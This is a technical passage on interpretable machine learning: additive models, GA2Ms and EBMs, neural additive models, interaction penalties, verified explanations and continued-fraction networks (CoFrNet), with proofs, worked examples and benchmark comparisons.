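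The model that backfitting found attains this bound. Its error is x1·x2 − (x1/2 + x2/2 − 1/4) = (x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2), which is at most 1/4 in absolute value. Its root-mean-square error is much smaller, 1/12 or about 0.083, and it accounts for six sevenths of the variance of the product. An additive model can therefore score well on a dataset while missing the interaction completely.

How closely an additive model can approximate a function depends on the function. For (2·x1 − 1)·(2·x2 − 1), the corner sum is 4, so every additive model has an error of at least 1 somewhere. The constant 0 has a maximum error of 1, so no additive model has a smaller maximum error.

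*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) proves that the converse also holds for a version of the corner test. Swapping the value of one feature between two inputs gives two new inputs, and the test takes the same alternating sum over all four points. If the sum is zero for every pair of inputs and every feature, the function is additive. The test works even for ReLU networks, whose mixed second derivatives are zero almost everywhere because their interactions lie in the creases between linear pieces.

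A link function g lets an additive model approximate some interactions, but every fixed, strictly increasing link fails on some function. With a logarithmic link, the model is e^(s0 + s1(x1) + s2(x2)), a product of curves, and it can approximate x1·x2 to any tolerance. No such link works for x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, which is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 at the other two corners. A model f with an error below 1/2 would be above 1/2 at the first two corners and below it at the others. Because g is increasing, g(f) would then have a larger sum over the first two corners than over the other two, but additivity requires the sums to be equal. Again, no such model has a smaller maximum error than a constant, in this case 1/2.

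### Adding pairs of features

A function of two features is still easy to draw, as a heat map. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added selected pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = s0 + Σ s_j(x_j) + Σ s_jk(x_j, x_k).

A GA2M is an additive model that also includes functions of pairs of features. It can represent x1·x2 exactly with one pairwise term, which can be shown as a heat map. Choosing the pairs is difficult because n features form n(n − 1)/2 of them.

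Lou and colleagues first fit the best model without pairs, freeze its curves and look for interactions in the remaining errors. To test a pair of features, their detection method, FAST, cuts each feature's range once, dividing the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error in each. It tries all positions for the two cuts and scores the pair by how much the best choice reduces the squared error. It computes the quadrant averages from running totals, without another pass through the data.

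In the running example, the remaining error is (x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2). The best cut on each feature is at 1/2. The average error in each resulting quadrant is +1/16 or −1/16, and predicting these averages removes 56% of the squared error. Cutting only one feature removes none of it, because the error averages zero on both sides of the cut. An ordinary decision tree chooses its cuts one at a time, so its first cut here would be arbitrary. Lou and colleagues fit the heat maps with small trees that choose three cuts together, one on the first feature and a separate cut on the second feature for each side of it. They combine many such trees by gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

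On an artificial function with ten features and 11 interacting pairs, FAST put ten of those pairs at the top of its ranking in about ten seconds, including the time to build the additive model. The most accurate alternative found all 11 but took almost a week. FAST is less reliable when data are scarce. With 100 features and many interactions, it needed about a million examples to rank the pairs reasonably well.

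On ten real datasets, adding pairs reduced the error of additive models by an average of 16% for regression and 19% for classification. Random forests, which average many unrestricted decision trees, reduced it by 17% and 21%. The largest gain in classification was on a letter-recognition dataset, where the error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6%, compared with 6.2% for random forests. But some of these GA2Ms had 1,000 pairs, which is too many heat maps for a person to study.

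The design reached a wide audience as the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as free software in *InterpretML*. An EBM boosts one feature at a time in a fixed rotation, with steps so small that the order of the features hardly matters. It then detects and adds pairs of features automatically. The trees for each feature add up to one step-shaped curve, which the software stores as a lookup table. To predict, it looks up one number per term, adds them and applies the inverse link function. From 2020, researchers also built additive models with a small neural network for each curve, but the corner test applies to them too.

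### Why pairs are not enough

A pairwise model fails on x1·x2·x3 for the same reason that an additive model fails on x1·x2. Give each corner of the unit cube a plus sign if it has an even number of zeros and a minus sign if it has an odd number, and add up the signed values of the model. A term that depends only on x1 and x2 has the same value at x3 = 0 and x3 = 1 but opposite signs, so it cancels. The same holds for every other term with at most two features, and the sum is 0. For x1·x2·x3 it is 1, since only the corner (1, 1, 1) counts. Eight corners are involved, so the largest error is at least 1/8. The pairwise model

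x1·x2·x3 − (x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2)·(x3 − 1/2)

attains this bound, because the triple product cancels when one multiplies out the brackets.

For a product of k features and a model with interactions of at most k − 1 features, the same argument gives a lower bound of 1/2^k on the error. This bound shrinks as k grows only because lower-order terms can approximate a plain product more closely. For (2·x1 − 1)·(2·x2 − 1)·(2·x3 − 1), the signed sum is 8, so every pairwise model has an error of at least 1, which is no better than the constant 0.

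A universal family of this kind therefore needs interactions of every order, up to all n features. Ten features give 10 single-feature curves, 45 pairs and 120 triples, and 1,023 possible terms in all. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs, 15,180 triples and about 70 trillion terms in all. Including the term that depends on all n features also makes universality trivial, because that term can be any function of them.

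One can include high-order interactions more cheaply by fixing their form. Wang (2025), in *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models*, adds a single product of curves to an additive model:

f = u1(x1)·u2(x2)·…·un(xn) + s1(x1) + … + sn(xn).

This represents the product of any number of features with only 2n curves. The curves are harder to read because each feature's effect now depends on the values of all the others, so Wang draws a range of possible curves for each feature. Wang also replaces polynomials with neural networks for the curves, arguing that polynomials cannot approximate arbitrary functions, but by Weierstrass's theorem they can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. The family is not universal because each model has only one product. For a rectangle with opposite corners (0, 0) and (a, b), the corner sum of a two-feature model of this kind is always a function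 of a times a function of b. The corner sum of x1·x2 + x1²·x2² is ab + a²b², which cannot be written as such a product.

### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate method that learned readable rules found that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because a model rated them "low risk" would have endangered them.

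The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets and fitted a GA2M to it. The dataset had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model had one curve for each feature and included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On 4,352 test patients, logistic regression scored 0.843, random forests 0.846, boosted trees 0.849, the additive model without pairs 0.854 and the GA2M 0.858.

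The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the pattern was visible in one graph. An expert can delete the graph or redraw it. Every term averages zero, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. The model found similar effects, which the 1990s project had not noticed, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Another odd curve revealed that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as 0.

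The contributions are in log-odds. The baseline is about −2.2, a risk of 10%. An age above 85 adds about 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C at least 1. If all the other terms were zero, the total would be about −0.85, a risk of 30%. Contributions add up only on this scale. A contribution of +1 raises the risk from 10% to 23%, but from 50% to 73%.

In a second study, models trained on 195,901 patients used 3,956 features to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days. The GA2M scored 0.7833 and boosted trees 0.7835. The GA2M had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read in full, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by their contribution for each patient. For one high-risk patient, the top four terms were all counts of previous hospital stays over different periods. How a model splits the contribution among such closely related features is partly arbitrary.

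The asthma case persuaded many people that a readable model was worth a small loss of accuracy, though the study found almost no loss. But its comparison left out the neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same dataset. The GA2M beat logistic regression by 0.014, so the networks may still have been slightly more accurate.

### How much accuracy additivity costs

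The accuracy lost by leaving out pairs varies greatly between datasets. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared EBMs with and without pairs on six tabular datasets, and also tested XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, and an ordinary neural network. The first three rows below show root-mean-square errors, where lower is better, and the rest show AUCs, where higher is better.

| Prediction task | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | Better of XGBoost and neural network |
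|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| House prices | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Wine quality | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Income | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

Leaving out all interactions barely hurt performance on the three classification tasks. For bike rentals it doubled the error, probably because the time of day matters differently on working days and at weekends. Adding pairwise interactions removed most of that extra error, but left a gap of about 20% to the best unrestricted model.

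Di Cecco removed interactions more gradually, by training a small network on house prices with a penalty on its corner sums. Removing 91% of the interactions, as measured by the squared corner sums, raised the mean squared error by only 0.008. Removing practically all of them raised it from 0.370 to 0.470, so nearly all of the increase came from the last 9% or so.

Additivity can help when data are scarce, because a restricted model is less able to fit noise. On three small clinical datasets, every additive method that Di Cecco tested beat the unrestricted network. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where high-order interactions dominate.

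XGBoost is no longer a good proxy for the best available accuracy. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, reported that the best method for each dataset had on average 9% less error than a tuned XGBoost ensemble. *TabAbax* (2026) gives TabArena results for 99 methods, and there the figure is 18%. The top methods are now tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on a great many tables. The best of them, Kumo-Tabular, is about 600 points ahead of XGBoost on the benchmark's Elo scale. A 400-point lead means winning ten out of eleven comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of them. Koike's comparison includes none of these models, so it probably understates how much accuracy additive models lose relative to the best current methods.

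Reaching the accuracies in the table also takes many pairs. By default, Koike's EBMs could use five pairs per feature, which allows 65 of the 78 possible heat maps for bike rentals. Koike argues that even one heat map is often too irregular to check against expert knowledge, and proposes replacing the heat maps with a few smooth hills and valleys, each over two features. With 15 of these, the error for bike rentals was 66.0, about a third higher than with the EBM's heat maps and a third lower than with curves alone.

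## 2020–2026: Additive models made of neural networks

Any method that can fit a curve can supply the shape functions of an additive model. Backfitting uses scatterplot smoothers and the EBM uses small trees. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses a small neural network f_j for each feature x_j, with one input and one output. Gradient descent trains all the networks at once, so there is no backfitting cycle. A 1999 design had also given each feature its own network, but each network had at most about five hidden units. A person had to inspect plots and decide when to add another unit.

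Readers interpret a neural additive model (NAM) like any other additive model, from one centred curve per feature. Its advantage over boosted trees is flexibility. For example, a single NAM can be trained on several tasks at once, an option that boosted-tree packages lacked. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six artificial prediction tasks that shared two of their three curves. One NAM trained on all six had a mean squared error of 0.712, compared with 1.083 for separate NAMs. Noise alone accounts for about 0.69.

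### Jagged curves

Shape functions fitted to real data often have sudden jumps. In records of intensive-care patients, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of blood oxygenation equalled 332, a dip that a smooth curve would have hidden. Most patients had never had this measurement, so their records contained the average, 332, instead. Doctors had probably skipped the test because these patients seemed healthy.

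Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary networks have trouble learning such curves. They took 100 evenly spaced values of x, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels for each. A ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data. The obstacle was training rather than what the network could represent, since it had enough units to fit every jump and the problem disappeared when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch.

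Their remedy was the exp-centred (ExU) unit,

h(x) = σ(e^w·(x − b)).

The slope is e^w, so increasing w from 3 to 5 raises it from about 20 to about 148. Gradient descent can create a steep step with a small change in w. The activation σ is a ReLU capped at 1, so with w = 4 the unit rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of 0.018. The weights start at around 3 to 4, which makes the curve jagged initially.

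Networks this jagged overfit easily, and the training procedure counters that in several ways. Dropout switches off random hidden units during training, and weight decay keeps the weights small. An output penalty adds the average squared output of the feature networks to the loss, so a curve stays near zero unless the data support a larger effect. Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks at random, which encourages correlated features to share a contribution when many ways of dividing it would fit the data. The predictions are averages over an ensemble of 20 NAMs, and plotting the members' curves together shows where they differ.

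The tuned settings suggest that ExU units and feature dropout were not always necessary. Tuning selected ExU units on only two of five datasets. On one, intensive-care mortality, ordinary units did equally well, with an AUC of about 0.829. On the other, card fraud, ExU units raised the AUC from about 0.974 to 0.980. The best feature dropout rate was zero on four of the five datasets.

The main benchmark compared NAMs with the standard methods of 2020. House prices and credit scores show root-mean-square errors, where lower is better.

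| Model | Intensive-care mortality (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The NAM and the EBM are within one standard deviation of each other on every dataset. The largest gap to an unrestricted model is on house prices, where the ordinary network's error is 12% lower. Di Cecco attributes most of that gap to location, because the effect of latitude on price depends on longitude. (The paper describes its AUCs as areas under the precision–recall curve. With frauds making up 0.17% of transactions, logistic regression would hardly reach 0.975 on that measure, so they are probably ordinary AUCs.)

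### Universality within a class

Agarwal and colleagues do not prove an approximation theorem, but one follows from earlier results. Suppose the target is continuous and additive on a box, g = c + g1(x1) + … + gn(xn). Each g_j is continuous because it differs from g only by a constant when every feature except x_j is fixed. By the universal approximation theorem for one feature, some network approximates g_j to within ε/n. Adding these n networks and the constant c gives a NAM within ε of g.

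The only continuous functions NAMs can approximate arbitrarily well are additive ones. A NAM's corner sums are all zero, so any function that NAMs can come arbitrarily close to must also have corner sums of zero. By Di Cecco's theorem, that function is additive. This limit holds for NAMs of any size. On x1·x2, for example, the error is always at least 1/4, however many neurons the NAM has.

NAMs are universal within the class of additive functions, meaning that every NAM is additive and NAMs can approximate any continuous additive function arbitrarily closely. Splines and boosted one-feature trees can do the same. Because additivity limits all these methods equally, differences in their accuracy come from their training or size.

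The theorem assumes the features can vary independently over a box. If x2 always equals x1 in the data, x1·x2 is the same as x1², which one curve can represent. An additive model can therefore fit correlated data well and still fail when the features start to vary separately.

Monotone networks are a second example of universality within a class. In a monotone network, raising a feature never lowers the output. One way to guarantee this is to allow only non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation. A person then knows the direction of each feature's effect, but not its size. A hospital could require that a history of asthma never lower the predicted risk of death.

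Whether networks with non-negative weights can approximate every continuous non-decreasing function depends on the activation. With ReLU they cannot, because non-negative combinations and compositions of ReLUs are always convex. For example, √x equals 0, 1/2 and 1 at x = 0, 1/4 and 1. A convex function's value at 1/4 is at most three quarters of its value at 0 plus one quarter of its value at 1, so every such ReLU network, whatever its depth, differs from √x by at least 1/8 at one or more of these points.

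Step activations do work with three hidden layers. Each first-layer unit switches on when one feature reaches a threshold. Each second-layer unit switches on only when several particular first-layer units are all on, which represents a condition such as x1 ≥ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.5. Each third-layer unit corresponds to one output level and switches on when any of its second-layer units is on. To approximate x1·x2, for example, the third-layer unit for level 0.3 uses second-layer units for points along the curve x1·x2 = 0.3, including (0.6, 0.5). The output adds an increment for each level reached, and spacing the levels and thresholds more closely can make the error arbitrarily small. All the weights are positive, and steep sigmoids can replace the steps.

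Monotone networks can therefore approximate the product on the unit square, which additive networks cannot. Additive networks can approximate (x1 − 1/2)², but monotone networks cannot. This target falls from 1/4 to 0 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 1/2, so any nondecreasing function has a maximum error of at least 1/8.

### Fewer parameters, more interactions

Later designs addressed weaknesses of the NAM. In the table, n is the number of features, P is the size of one small network, and the order is the largest number of features that can interact in one term.

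| Design | Formula | Adjustable numbers | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | s0 + Σ f_j(x_j) | about n·P | 1 |
| Neural basis model | s0 + Σ_j Σ_b a_jb·h_b(x_j), with B shared curves h_b | shared network + n·B | 1 |
| NODE-GAM | sum of soft trees, each limited to one feature or one pair | grows with the number and depth of the trees | 1 or 2 |
| GAMI-Net | s0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k), with m chosen pairs | about (n + m)·P | 2 |
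| Scalable polynomial additive model | s0 + Σ w_j·x_j + Σ λ_r·(u_r·x)^p_r, with R powers | about n·R | highest power |
| Sparse interaction additive network | s0 + Σ f_G(x_G), with m chosen groups G | about m·P | largest group |

The neural basis model reduces the number of parameters by learning one set of curves for all features and giving each feature its own weights for combining them. In a NAM, a feature network with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units has 6,401 parameters, so a model for the 3,956 features of the hospital readmission study would have 25 million. A neural basis model for the same features would have about 458,000, including 62,820 in a shared network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 128 units and 100 output curves. However, if all features have the same range and there are fewer shared curves than features, the model cannot approximate an arbitrary set of unrelated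 shape functions. It is therefore universal among additive functions only if the number of shared curves can grow.

In *NODE-GAM*, Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) built the shape functions from soft decision trees, whose splits are gradual enough for gradient descent to adjust. They report higher accuracy than other additive models on large datasets. Because the trees are differentiable, the researchers could also pre-train the model on the features alone, without outcomes, which improved its accuracy further.

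*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) adds networks for pairs of features. It trains the single-feature networks first and then fits the pair networks to the remaining errors, in the same order as a GA2M. Yang et al. found its accuracy competitive with the EBM's.

The scalable polynomial additive model reaches higher orders by using powers of weighted sums. It represents x1·x2 with two squares, those of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. With 3,956 features, a full quadratic polynomial has about 7.8 million second-order coefficients, while 100 squares need about 400,000 numbers. A person can multiply out the squares to recover the coefficient of any particular product. For a fixed highest power the family is not universal. If both the power and the number of terms can grow, it contains every polynomial and is universal. (Additive networks on learned projections go one step further and learn a curve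 for each weighted sum.)

Sparse interaction additive networks fit a small network to each of a few selected groups of features. They are universal approximators only if one group is allowed to contain all the features, and that group's network is as hard to interpret as an ordinary one.

### Finding interactions among thousands of features

Testing every pair of features is impractical when there are many features. Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, describe brain-activity data with about 500 observations and 11,000 features, which form 60 million pairs. Their method first fits an additive model that sets most features' curves to zero, and discards those features. It then searches for pairs among the remaining features only, using a penalty that removes whole terms at a time. Finally, it trains one network for each main effect and a shared network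 for the interacting features.

The first step relies on what Hung and colleagues call an effect footprint, the average value of the interaction for a given value of one feature. For x1·x2 with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the footprint of x1 is x1/2, so the method keeps x1. For (x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2), the footprint is zero everywhere, and the method discards both features. They prove that footprints are flat only in such cases, which they consider rare in real data. They report that in simulations the method recovered interactions, including "pure interactions" that other methods miss, with almost no false positives.

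That last claim holds only for a weak sense of "pure". A footprint is itself a single-feature effect, which appears as a curve in an additive model, so the method misses any interaction without one, such as the centred product. The FAST method of Lou and colleagues finds the centred product, but it has to try every pair of features.

Wang's multiplicative-additive model needs no search, because its single product of curves involves all the features. But the product causes a problem for attribution. Multiplying one curve by 100,000 and dividing another by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the first curve's feature look dominant. Wang therefore rescales each curve in the product to equal 1 at zero. This is impossible for a curve that equals 0 at zero, as both curves do when the product represents x1·x2.

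Wang added the sum of curves because a product alone had performed slightly worse than a polynomial additive model on a diabetes dataset (AUC 0.849 versus 0.853). The reported spreads across test splits exceed 0.1, so this difference is weak evidence that the product is worse. The combined model with neural-network curves did significantly better than both the product alone and existing additive models.

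### Penalising interactions in an ordinary network

All these designs fix in advance which interactions are possible. Di Cecco's quadrilateral loss instead discourages interactions while an ordinary network trains. For two data points x and x′ and a feature j, let

Q = f(x) − f(x with feature j from x′) − f(x′ with feature j from x) + f(x′).

This is the corner sum for one swap. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the average of Q². Computing Q requires running the network on only four inputs.

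For f = x1·x2, Q equals (x1 − x1′)·(x2 − x2′). If both features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible fit under the penalty is

x1/2 + x2/2 − 1/4 + (x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2)/(1 + 4λ).

With λ = 0 this is the exact product. With λ = 1 it keeps a fifth of the interaction, and as λ grows it approaches the additive model that backfitting produced.

A penalty of only λ = 0.1 removed 91% of the squared corner sums on house prices. The same calculation for eight independent features predicts that this value should remove at most half. The difference is probably due to correlation between the features. Combining the latitude of Los Angeles with the longitude of San Francisco gives a point in the Pacific Ocean, where the penalty can change the network's predictions without affecting its accuracy.

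Di Cecco also tracked each feature's interactions during training. Latitude and longitude initially had the largest interactions, but the penalty reduced them more than 1,300-fold. Average household occupancy initially had the smallest, and the penalty reduced them only sixfold. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between features' initial and final interactions averaged just 0.25. Ranking interactions in an unpenalised network is therefore an unreliable guide to which ones a more restricted model will need.

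A comparison on six datasets shows how much training affects the accuracy of additive models. It included four exactly additive methods: a NAM, backfitting with neural networks, boosted one-feature trees, and a single network shared by all features. The shared network g produces each curve by varying one feature and holding the others at their means. (Applied to g = x1·x2 on the unit square, this again gives x1/2 + x2/2 − 1/4.) The NAM had the highest average error of the four on every dataset, although all four fit the same class of functions. It was a small version, with neither ExU units nor an ensemble, so the result is weak evidence about a carefully tuned NAM.

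An ordinary network trained with λ = 1 had a lower average error than this NAM on all six datasets, and kept an average of 15% of the unpenalised network's interactions. On three datasets, the best exactly additive method beat the unpenalised network. The largest difference was in predicting concrete strength, where boosted one-feature trees had half the unpenalised network's squared error.

Choosing λ by accuracy alone defeats its purpose of limiting interactions. On house prices, automatic tuning selected a λ of about 0.06, which restored most of the accuracy by allowing most of the useful interactions. Di Cecco recommends first deciding how much interaction is acceptable. The guarantee is also weaker than a NAM's, because the penalty only acts on swaps between data points and the network may still have interactions elsewhere.

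### Proving which features are enough

Additivity also makes it easier to prove statements about a model's predictions. Suppose a network approves a loan. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if fixing those features guarantees approval, however the other features vary within a given distance of their actual values. The smallest such set is the most informative. Checking a set requires a verifier, a program that either proves that a network's output meets a condition throughout a region or finds a counterexample. For ordinary networks, the number of checks needed to find the smallest set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

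*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that NAMs need far fewer. Suppose the model approves a loan if its sum is at least 0, and this applicant's sum is 1. Letting feature j vary can lower the sum by at most feature j's current contribution minus the minimum of f_j over the allowed interval. Because the model is additive, these maximum drops add up across features.

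Suppose five features have drops of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The first three can vary together because their drops total 0.6, but adding the fourth would bring the total to 1.1, which is over the limit. The smallest explanation therefore fixes the two features with the largest drops. The usual method goes through the features in an arbitrary order and lets each one vary if it can. If it starts with the features whose drops are 0.9 and 0.1, it can't let any others vary, so its explanation fixes three features instead of two.

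The method has two stages:

1. For each feature, the verifier answers questions of the form "is f_j at least m on the whole interval?". Each answer halves the range in which the minimum can lie. The search stops once the ranges of possible drops for different features no longer overlap, which gives their order.
2. A second binary search finds the smallest k for which fixing the k features with the largest drops is sufficient. Here the verifier checks the whole model.

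If the k features with the largest drops are not sufficient, no other k features are, because any other choice releases features whose total drop is at least as large. With 23 features, the second stage takes about five checks, compared with 23 for the one-by-one method and up to 8.4 million for trying every subset.

This argument fails when features interact. For x1·x2 at (0.9, 0.9), letting one feature fall to 0.6 lowers the output by 0.27, but letting both fall lowers it by 0.45, not by 0.54, the sum of the separate drops. The drop from one feature generally depends on which others can vary, so the features have no fixed order. In monotone networks, by contrast, checking a set is easy because the worst case is always at the lowest allowed values of the free features, but Bassan and colleagues note that finding the smallest set remains difficult.

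Calling the number of checks logarithmic assumes one processor per feature. The total number of checks in the first stage still grows in proportion to the number of features, though each check involves only a small network and three checks per feature are often enough. A one-feature network can also be hard to verify in theory, since the curve a deep ReLU network computes can have exponentially many bends.

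The experiments measured the average explanation size and the time to compute an explanation for one prediction. The one-by-one method released features in order of their effect on the output, starting with the smallest.

| Dataset | Features | New method | One-by-one method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 20 | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
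| Home-equity loans | 23 | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method was slower on home-equity loans but gave smaller explanations. The breast cancer comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is, because the one-by-one method's average time exceeds the 600-second limit, so many of its runs must have stopped early. Explanations also depend on how far the features may vary. For home-equity loans, the average size falls from 5.6 features to 2.8 when the allowed distance is a fifth as large.

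Bassan and colleagues also estimated each curve's minimum from 1,000 evenly spaced points, much as one would to plot it. This took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on home-equity loans. A NAM's curves describe its predictions exactly, but a plot of them can miss a narrow dip between two points, and the ExU unit was designed to make such dips easy to learn.

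## 2021: Continued-fraction networks and how their attributions are computed

Additive networks are readable because they leave out interactions between features or limit them to a few chosen groups. Puri and colleagues presented CoFrNet, a network whose formula is a continued fraction, at NeurIPS in December 2021. It lets all the features interact, but enough is known about the algebra of continued fractions that a person can still work out what each feature does.

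### From numbers to functions

A continued fraction writes a number as a whole number plus one over another such expression. For 1.3, the whole part is 1 and the rest is 0.3. The reciprocal of 0.3 is 10/3, or 3 + 1/3, so

1.3 = 1 + 1/(3 + 1/3).

For an irrational number such as π the process never ends, but stopping it at successive levels gives the approximations 3, 3 + 1/7 = 22/7, 333/106, and 355/113. The last is correct to six decimal places. From 22/7 on, each approximation is closer to π than any other fraction with the same or a smaller denominator.

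Functions have continued fractions too, with the variable inside the terms. The natural logarithm is an example:

ln(1 + x) = x/(1 + x/(2 + x/(3 + 4x/(4 + …)))).

At x = 1 the logarithm is 0.6931. Stopping the fraction after the 4 gives 0.6923, while the first four terms of the usual power series, x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/4, give 0.5833. At x = 3 the logarithm is 1.386, the fraction gives 1.364 and the power series gives −12.75. The series fails there because the logarithm falls to minus infinity at x = −1, and a power series around zero cannot converge farther from zero than the nearest such point. The fraction converges for every positive x.

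### The ladder and its three variants

The basic unit of a CoFrNet is the ladder:

f(x) = a0 + 1/(a1 + 1/(a2 + … + 1/a_d)).

Each term a_k is a linear function of the features, a constant plus a weighted sum. Each term has its own weights, which training adjusts. The numerators are all 1.

The network computes a ladder from the bottom up. It evaluates a_d, takes the reciprocal, adds a_{d-1}, takes the reciprocal again, and continues until it has added a_0. Each step is a layer, and the depth d is the number of divisions. The reciprocal is the only nonlinear operation. Every layer receives the original features as well as the result from the layer below, whereas in a multilayer perceptron only the first layer receives the features.

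A ladder with 40 features and depth 12 has only 13 linear terms and 533 parameters. Multiplied out, it is one polynomial divided by another, with a denominator of degree 12. A general polynomial of that degree in 40 features has about 206 billion coefficients. The ladder covers only a tiny part of the space of such polynomials, but it can represent high-degree functions without storing a coefficient for every monomial.

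A CoFrNet's output is a weighted sum of ladders. Puri and colleagues propose three variants:

- In CoFrNet-F, every ladder receives all the features.
- In CoFrNet-D, every ladder receives a single feature. The model is therefore additive.
- CoFrNet-DL combines single-feature ladders with full ladders of increasing depth, starting at depth two.

Because CoFrNet-D is additive, its error on x1·x2 is at least 1/4 somewhere on the unit square, however deep its ladders are. CoFrNet-F can approximate the product with four ladders that each contain one division:

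x1·x2 ≈ 125·[1/(10 + x1 + x2) + 1/(10 − x1 − x2) − 1/(10 + x1 − x2) − 1/(10 − x1 + x2)].

The largest error on the unit square is about 0.042, and replacing 10 with a large enough number c, and 125 with c³/8, makes it as small as one likes. Whether CoFrNets can approximate every continuous function is a separate question, which Puri and colleagues answer with a different construction. The four fractions do not look like a product, so the form alone does not make the model readable. Puri and colleagues offer two ways to extract attributions from the model. IBM's US patent *Interpretable neural network architecture using continued fractions* (Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2026) claims both methods and the three variants.

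### Reading the gradient from continuants

One way is to compute the ladder's gradient at a given input. It uses continuants, polynomials that turn the nested fraction into a single ratio. Write K(a_k, …, a_d) for the continuant of the terms from a_k down to the bottom of the ladder. The continuant of no terms is 1, the continuant of a_d alone is a_d, and the others follow from the recursion

K(a_k, …, a_d) = a_k·K(a_(k+1), …, a_d) + K(a_(k+2), …, a_d).

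The value of the ladder is then

f = K(a0, …, a_d) / K(a1, …, a_d).

Take the ladder

f = x1 + 1/(1 + x2 + 1/(2 + x1))

at the point (1, 2). Its terms are a0 = x1 = 1, a1 = 1 + x2 = 3 and a2 = 2 + x1 = 3. From the bottom up, the continuants are K(a2) = 3, K(a1, a2) = 3·3 + 1 = 10 and K(a0, a1, a2) = 1·10 + 3 = 13. The value is 13/10 = 1.3, and the ladder at this point is exactly the continued fraction for 1.3 above.

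For the gradient, let z_k be the part of the fraction that begins at a_k, so that z_k = a_k + 1/z_(k+1). The derivative of 1/z is −1/z². A change in a_k has to pass through k reciprocals to reach the output, so the chain rule multiplies k such factors:

∂f/∂a_k = (−1)^k / (z1·z2·…·z_k)².

Each z_i is itself a ratio of neighbouring continuants, K(a_i, …, a_d)/K(a_(i+1), …, a_d). In the product almost everything cancels, which leaves

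∂f/∂a_k = (−1)^k · [K(a_(k+1), …, a_d) / K(a1, …, a_d)]².

Puri and colleagues prove the same formula with determinants. To get the slope in a feature x_j, multiply each of these derivatives by w_jk, the weight of x_j in the term a_k, and add up:

∂f/∂x_j = Σ(k = 0 to d) (−1)^k · [K(a_(k+1), …, a_d) / K(a1, …, a_d)]² · w_jk.

In the example, the derivatives are 1 for a0, −(3/10)² = −0.09 for a1 and (1/10)² = 0.01 for a2. The feature x1 appears in a0 and a2 with weight 1, so its slope is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The feature x2 appears only in a1, so its slope is −0.09. As a check, raising x2 from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output from 1.3 to 1.2913, a drop of 0.0087, which is close to the predicted 0.009.

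The formula also shows that, for every input, the sign of each term's influence depends only on its position, because a squared ratio is never negative. Increasing a term in an even position raises the output, and increasing one in an odd position lowers it. In the example, one can tell from the weights alone that the ladder rises with x1 and falls with x2, though only between poles. The function 1/x, for instance, falls on both sides of zero but jumps from minus infinity to plus infinity at zero. If a feature has positive weights in both even and odd positions, the direction of its effect can change from input to input.

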